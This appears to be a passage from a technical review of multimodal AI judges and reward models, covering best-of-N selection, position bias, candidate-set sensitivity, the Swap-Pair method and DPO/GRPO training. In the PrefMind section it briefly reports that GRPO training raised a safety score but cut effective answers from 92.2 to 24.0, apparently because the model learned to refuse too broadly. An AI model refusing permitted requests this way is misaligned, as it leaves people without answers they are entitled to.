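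Zhang and colleagues also counted how often at least one of the 15 verdicts was right. The figure approached 100 percent, which they take as a sign that R1-Reward could potentially classify every pair correctly. But a coin tossed 15 times would give at least one right verdict on

1 − 0.5¹⁵ ≈ 99.997 percent

of pairs. Even a judge that is right only 20 percent of the time on a pair would succeed at least once in 15 tries about 96 percent of the time. The result shows that R1-Reward's verdicts vary between samples, and little more.

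### Selecting from a model's own answers

Wang and colleagues tested best-of-N selection on five benchmarks with known answers. LLaVA-Critic-R1 wrote 128 answers to each question at temperature 0.9, then chose one by knockout, settling ties at random. The table compares this method with a single answer, the most common final answer among the 128, and a knockout judged by the untrained base model. The last column gives the share of questions for which at least one of the 128 answers was right. All figures are percentages.

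| Benchmark | One answer | Most common answer | Base model as judge | LLaVA-Critic-R1 as judge | Any of 128 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 74.0 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 78.9 | 94.8 |
| MathVerse | 49.7 | 54.7 | 55.2 | 60.9 | 87.5 |
| MathVision | 30.6 | 32.9 | 34.7 | 44.1 | 97.7 |
| MMMU | 55.2 | 60.0 | 61.9 | 66.4 | 95.9 |
| MMStar | 65.1 | 67.4 | 67.9 | 69.7 | 93.6 |

Using LLaVA-Critic-R1 to choose answers raised the average from 54.9 to 64.0 percent, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 16.5 percent. With the base model judging the same answers, the average was 59.4 percent, so about half of the gain came from judge training. The base model's result was only about a point better than taking the most common answer, which requires no judge.

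Wang and colleagues see the last column as a sign of how much the judge could still improve. But as with the 15 verdicts, it overstates what a better judge could achieve, because a model that guessed among four options would almost certainly pick the right one at least once in 128 tries.

The version of the judge that started from the base model answered less well on its own than the version that started from ThinkLite-VL, but its better judging made up for this. The ThinkLite-VL version averaged 57.2 percent on these benchmarks on its own. After selection it averaged 63.5 percent, slightly below the base-model version.

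PhyCritic produced a smaller gain, from 54.3 to 60.8 percent accuracy, when it chose among 32 answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had written to each question in CosmosReason1-Bench. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a model trained on physical reasoning helped much less as judges, or not at all. But PhyCritic answers 63.9 percent of these questions correctly when asked directly, so a developer who had both models would get better results from a single PhyCritic answer than from 32 Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers and 31 comparisons.

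Li and colleagues tested whether a judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench predicts how useful it is for choosing among many answers. Six judges each chose among eight answers to each question from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level problems. Selection by the best judge, GPT-4o, raised the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 35.7 to 52.5 percent. Across the six judges, the correlation between VL-RewardBench accuracy and the gain from selection was 0.91 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B's answers and 0.95 for Qwen2-VL-7B's.

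Six judges are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.91 from six points is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.99. Some of VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs also come from MMMU-Pro, so the two tests overlap in subject. The result is good evidence that the benchmark separates very weak judges from strong ones, but weaker evidence that it separates judges whose scores are close.

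### How a worse image can change the winner

A judge can also see all the candidates in one prompt and name the best, which takes a single call. But its choice between two good candidates may depend on what else is in the prompt. Chang and colleagues measured this effect in judges of generated images in November 2026 and called it candidate-set sensitivity.

In the researchers' main example, Qwen3-VL-32B picks image A from three images for the same prompt, and people also ranked A first. The researchers then add image D, which a model had generated for a different prompt. Qwen3-VL-32B rates D alone at 1.1 out of 10, and it picks A over D and B over D in pairwise comparisons. But with D in the list, it switches from A to B with near certainty.

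For the full test, the researchers took 300 prompts and the three images that people had ranked highest for each. They added a fourth image, trying up to fifty in turn. Each added image had to be clearly worse than A and B according to the judge, meaning that it was rated at least one point lower than both and lost to both in either order. They then checked whether the winner depended on which image they had added. As a control, they repeated the test with fifty copies of a single worse image, differing only by small shifts in position and brightness.

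The table gives the percentage of sets in which the winner varied with the added image. The last column gives the difference between worse images and copies under Swap-Pair, the researchers' own method.

| Judge | Worse images | Near-identical copies | Difference | Difference with Swap-Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1 | 9.0 | 31.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5 | 17.1 | 22.4 | 1.3 |
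| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6 | 10.1 | 23.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 45.3 | 18.1 | 27.2 | 0.3 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 46.4 | 17.6 | 28.9 | 0.4 |

The differences of 22 to 31 points show how much more often the winner varied across fifty tries, not how often one bad image changes the winner. A single worse image changed the winner about as often as a single near-copy or a plain gray square did. So almost any fourth image can disturb the choice, and different images disturb it in different directions. Someone who tried fifty images would have a good chance of finding one that changes the result. The added image itself almost never won.

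Averaging over image order did not help. When the researchers showed Qwen3-VL-32B each list in four rotations and averaged the probabilities, the difference was 24.7 points. The effect also appeared when Qwen3-VL-8B chose among three written answers to questions from VL-RewardBench, so it isn't limited to generated images.

In training, the candidates are a group of rollouts. The researchers had Qwen3-VL-8B rank 128 groups of eight images, then shuffled each group and had the model rank it again. The top image changed in 62.5 percent of groups. At least one image's GRPO advantage changed sign in 89 percent of groups, so training would have reinforced that image under one order and discouraged it under the other.

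### Swap-Pair's cover rule

Swap-Pair shows the judge two images per prompt and judges each pair in both orders. It adds the judge's log-odds from the two orders to get the pair's margin, and the sign of the margin determines which image wins. Because each prompt contains only those two images, adding a third candidate can't change their margin.

Adding a candidate can still change the winner when images are ranked by number of wins, as another of the paper's examples shows. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so each has one win, and A wins the tie on the size of the margins. Then D joins, beating A but losing to B and C. B and C now have two wins each, and B wins that tie because it beats C. The winner changes from A to B even though D is no better than C, which beats both D and A, the only image D beats.

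Swap-Pair removes such candidates before it counts wins. One candidate covers another if it beats that candidate and also beats everything that candidate beats. The rule works as follows:

1. Remove every covered candidate, and repeat until none is left.
2. Count wins among the survivors, with half a point for a tie.
3. If several survivors share the top score, add up their margins against each other and take the highest.

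In the example, C covers D, so D drops out and A wins as before. Chang and colleagues prove that adding a covered candidate never changes the winner if the margins between the other candidates stay the same. A candidate that loses every comparison is always covered, but plain win counts can also handle that case because every other candidate gains one win. The cover rule is needed for candidates that win some comparisons.

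The guarantee concerns consistency, not quality, and a new candidate that nothing covers can still change the winner.

To test the choices, the researchers had Qwen3-VL-8B pick one image from each of 256 groups of eight. They scored the picks with HPSv2.1, a separate model trained on human preferences. A score of 100 means always picking the image that HPSv2.1 rates highest, and zero means doing no better than picking at random. The last column instead uses human ratings on groups of nine images from a public benchmark.

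| Method | Calls for eight images | HPSv2.1 | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each image alone | 8 | 43.1 | 31.0 |
| List all in one prompt | 1 | 47.5 | 27.6 |
| List all, average of eight rotations | 8 | 58.0 | 33.8 |
| Knockout, one order | 7 | 48.7 | 29.8 |
| All pairs, one order | 28 | 47.7 | 30.7 |
| All pairs, votes in both orders | 56 | 56.1 | 35.1 |
| Swap-Pair | 56 | 64.2 | 38.0 |

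Swap-Pair came first on both measures. Comparing all pairs in one order took 28 calls and was hardly better than a single list, so extra comparisons help little if they all share the same position bias. If 56 calls are too many, averaging the list over eight rotations may be the best compromise, although the winner would still depend on the other candidates. Even Swap-Pair achieved little more than a third of the possible gain as measured by the human ratings.

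### Training on the judge's choices

A developer can use a judge's choices to train the model that writes the answers. One method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Let π be the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives it. The loss is

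−log σ( β [ log(π/π₀ for the preferred answer) − log(π/π₀ for the rejected answer) ] )

where β is a constant. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with β log(π/π₀) in place of the reward score. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

Xiong and colleagues used PhyCritic to make such pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote eight answers to each training question, PhyCritic compared them all in both orders, and the best and worst became the preferred and rejected answers. After DPO, the model's accuracy on CosmosReason1-Bench rose from 54.3 to 60.0 percent. Using PhyCritic to choose among 32 answers gave a similar 60.8 percent, but the trained model needs to write only one answer.

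For comparison, the researchers trained another copy on randomly chosen pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and it reached 57.5 percent. They conclude that PhyCritic's verdicts contain useful information beyond correctness. But the two methods also select pairs differently, since one takes the best and worst answers in each group and the other chooses at random. They may also draw pairs from different questions, because a group of eight correct answers has a best and a worst but no incorrect answer. A test with the same questions and number of pairs would separate these explanations.

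PrefMind, from October 2026, trains the judge and the answering model together. When the answering model rewrites a preferred answer, the judge compares the new version with the original, and its verdict becomes the reward. No preference label exists for the new answer, so the verdict goes unchecked. Zou and colleagues use it to train only the answering model.

PrefMind raised the answering model's average score across eight measures of answer quality by 2.4 points at 2 billion and 4 billion parameters and by 3.5 points at 8 billion. At 2 billion, the model scored 59.3 with PrefMind, lower than with ordinary DPO (60.4) or GRPO (61.3). GPT-4.1 graded the answers on benchmarks that needed a model as grader, so these gains depend partly on the preferences of another judge model.

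Models that judged more accurately did not always improve more at answering. At 4 billion parameters, models trained with PPO and GRPO judged more accurately than PrefMind's answering model, but their answers improved less. When the researchers gave judging more weight in PrefMind's training, its judging accuracy rose by about 1.5 points, but its gain in answer quality shrank. Using separate models for judging and answering also helped, since a single model that alternated between the two roles judged almost as well but gained only 0.4 points on its answers.

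The same experiments show that optimizing one score can lower another. GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a safety test from 57.2 to 74.7, but its score for effective answers on another benchmark fell from 92.2 to 24.0. Zou and colleagues suggest that the model learned to refuse too broadly. With PrefMind, the score for effective answers fell by only 3 points, but the safety score rose by only about 5.

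### Pair verdicts as a GRPO reward

Chang and colleagues tested how much the method of asking a judge matters. They used GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, on groups of eight images, and changed only how the judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, supplied the reward. For Swap-Pair, an image's reward is the share of the other seven images it beats, with half credit for ties. The cover rule isn't used here because every image needs a reward, not just the winner.

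The table shows how often HPSv2.1 preferred the trained generator's image to the original generator's, in percent.

| Source of the reward | After 200 steps | After 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each image alone | 56.2 | – |
| List all in one prompt | 55.0 | 58.6 |
| List all, average of eight rotations | 62.1 | 67.2 |
| All pairs, one order | 62.6 | 68.1 |
| All pairs, votes in both orders | 63.2 | 69.9 |
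| Swap-Pair | 66.4 | 74.3 |

When each pair is judged in only one order, position bias gets into the training reward. The first image in each group always came first in its comparisons, and its reward averaged 0.625. The last image always came second, and its reward averaged 0.376. The generator had produced the images in no particular order of quality, so this difference came from position bias. With Swap-Pair, the average was 0.50 at every position in the group.

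Human raters also preferred the Swap-Pair generator's images, though by smaller margins. In 1,500 judgments per comparison, they chose its image over the original generator's 62.0 percent of the time and over that of the generator trained on single lists 58.6 percent of the time. They chose it over the image from the generator trained on votes in both orders 53.1 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval from 49.4 to 56.9. Because that interval includes 50 percent, people may see no difference between the results of adding log-odds and counting votes, even though the HPSv2.1 scores differ.

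Swap-Pair nearly doubles the time per training step, from 43.6 to 81.2 seconds. Generating the images and updating the model take 41.8 seconds either way, so judging takes about 39 seconds instead of 2. The extra time was worthwhile in this experiment, because the Swap-Pair generator scored higher after 200 steps and 4.5 GPU-hours than the generator trained on single lists did after 600 steps and 7.3 GPU-hours. But the judge gave each verdict as a single token, and judging would take far longer if it wrote a rationale before each of the 56 verdicts.

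### Scoring all the answers at once

A scalar reward model avoids these calls, and Yang and colleagues designed one that still compares the candidates. Their model reads the image, the question and all N answers as one sequence, with a special token between answers. A small network turns the vector at each answer's last token into a score r, and training minimizes

loss = −log( exp(r of the best answer) / sum of exp(r) over all N answers )

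With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. About a third of the 436,000 training examples have more than two ranked answers.

Scoring all the answers together lets the model process the image or video only once, which saves the most time when that input is long. Scoring four answers together was up to 3.9 times as fast as scoring them separately for a video, and about twice as fast for an image. The time stayed nearly constant as the number of answers about a video grew from 2 to 16.

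Reading the answers together also improved accuracy, but how much depended on the underlying model. In a comparison on a smaller training set, the average over six benchmarks rose from 54.0 to 64.8 percent with Molmo2-4B and from 63.0 to 65.1 percent with Qwen3-VL-4B. The Qwen model's gain came mainly from choosing the best of four answers, and it did better on three of the image-pair benchmarks when it scored answers separately.

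Choosing the best of four answers is still difficult. On 240 image questions with human rankings, the full Molmo2 model picked the top answer 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 87.1 percent for GPT-5 and 25 percent for guessing. On videos it reached 50.7 percent, about the same as GPT-5.

The joint scorer worked better than a separate scorer as a GRPO reward. Yang and colleagues trained Molmo2-4B for 500 steps on open-ended questions, with four rollouts per question. Its win rate on WildVision rose from 54.6 to 60.2 percent with the joint scorer and to 55.8 percent with the separate one. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of visual conversation, its score rose from 92.4 to 97.0 with the joint scorer and fell to 91.6 with the separate one. With the joint scorer, its scores on standard short-answer benchmarks stayed about the same.

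Joint scoring lacks the independence that protects Swap-Pair. Each answer's score can depend on the answers before it but not on those after it. A bad answer added at the end therefore can't change the earlier scores, while the same answer placed at the start could change all the others. Yang and colleagues shuffled the answers during training to discourage position bias, but shuffling doesn't make an answer's score independent of the other answers. They tested accuracy with at most four answers.
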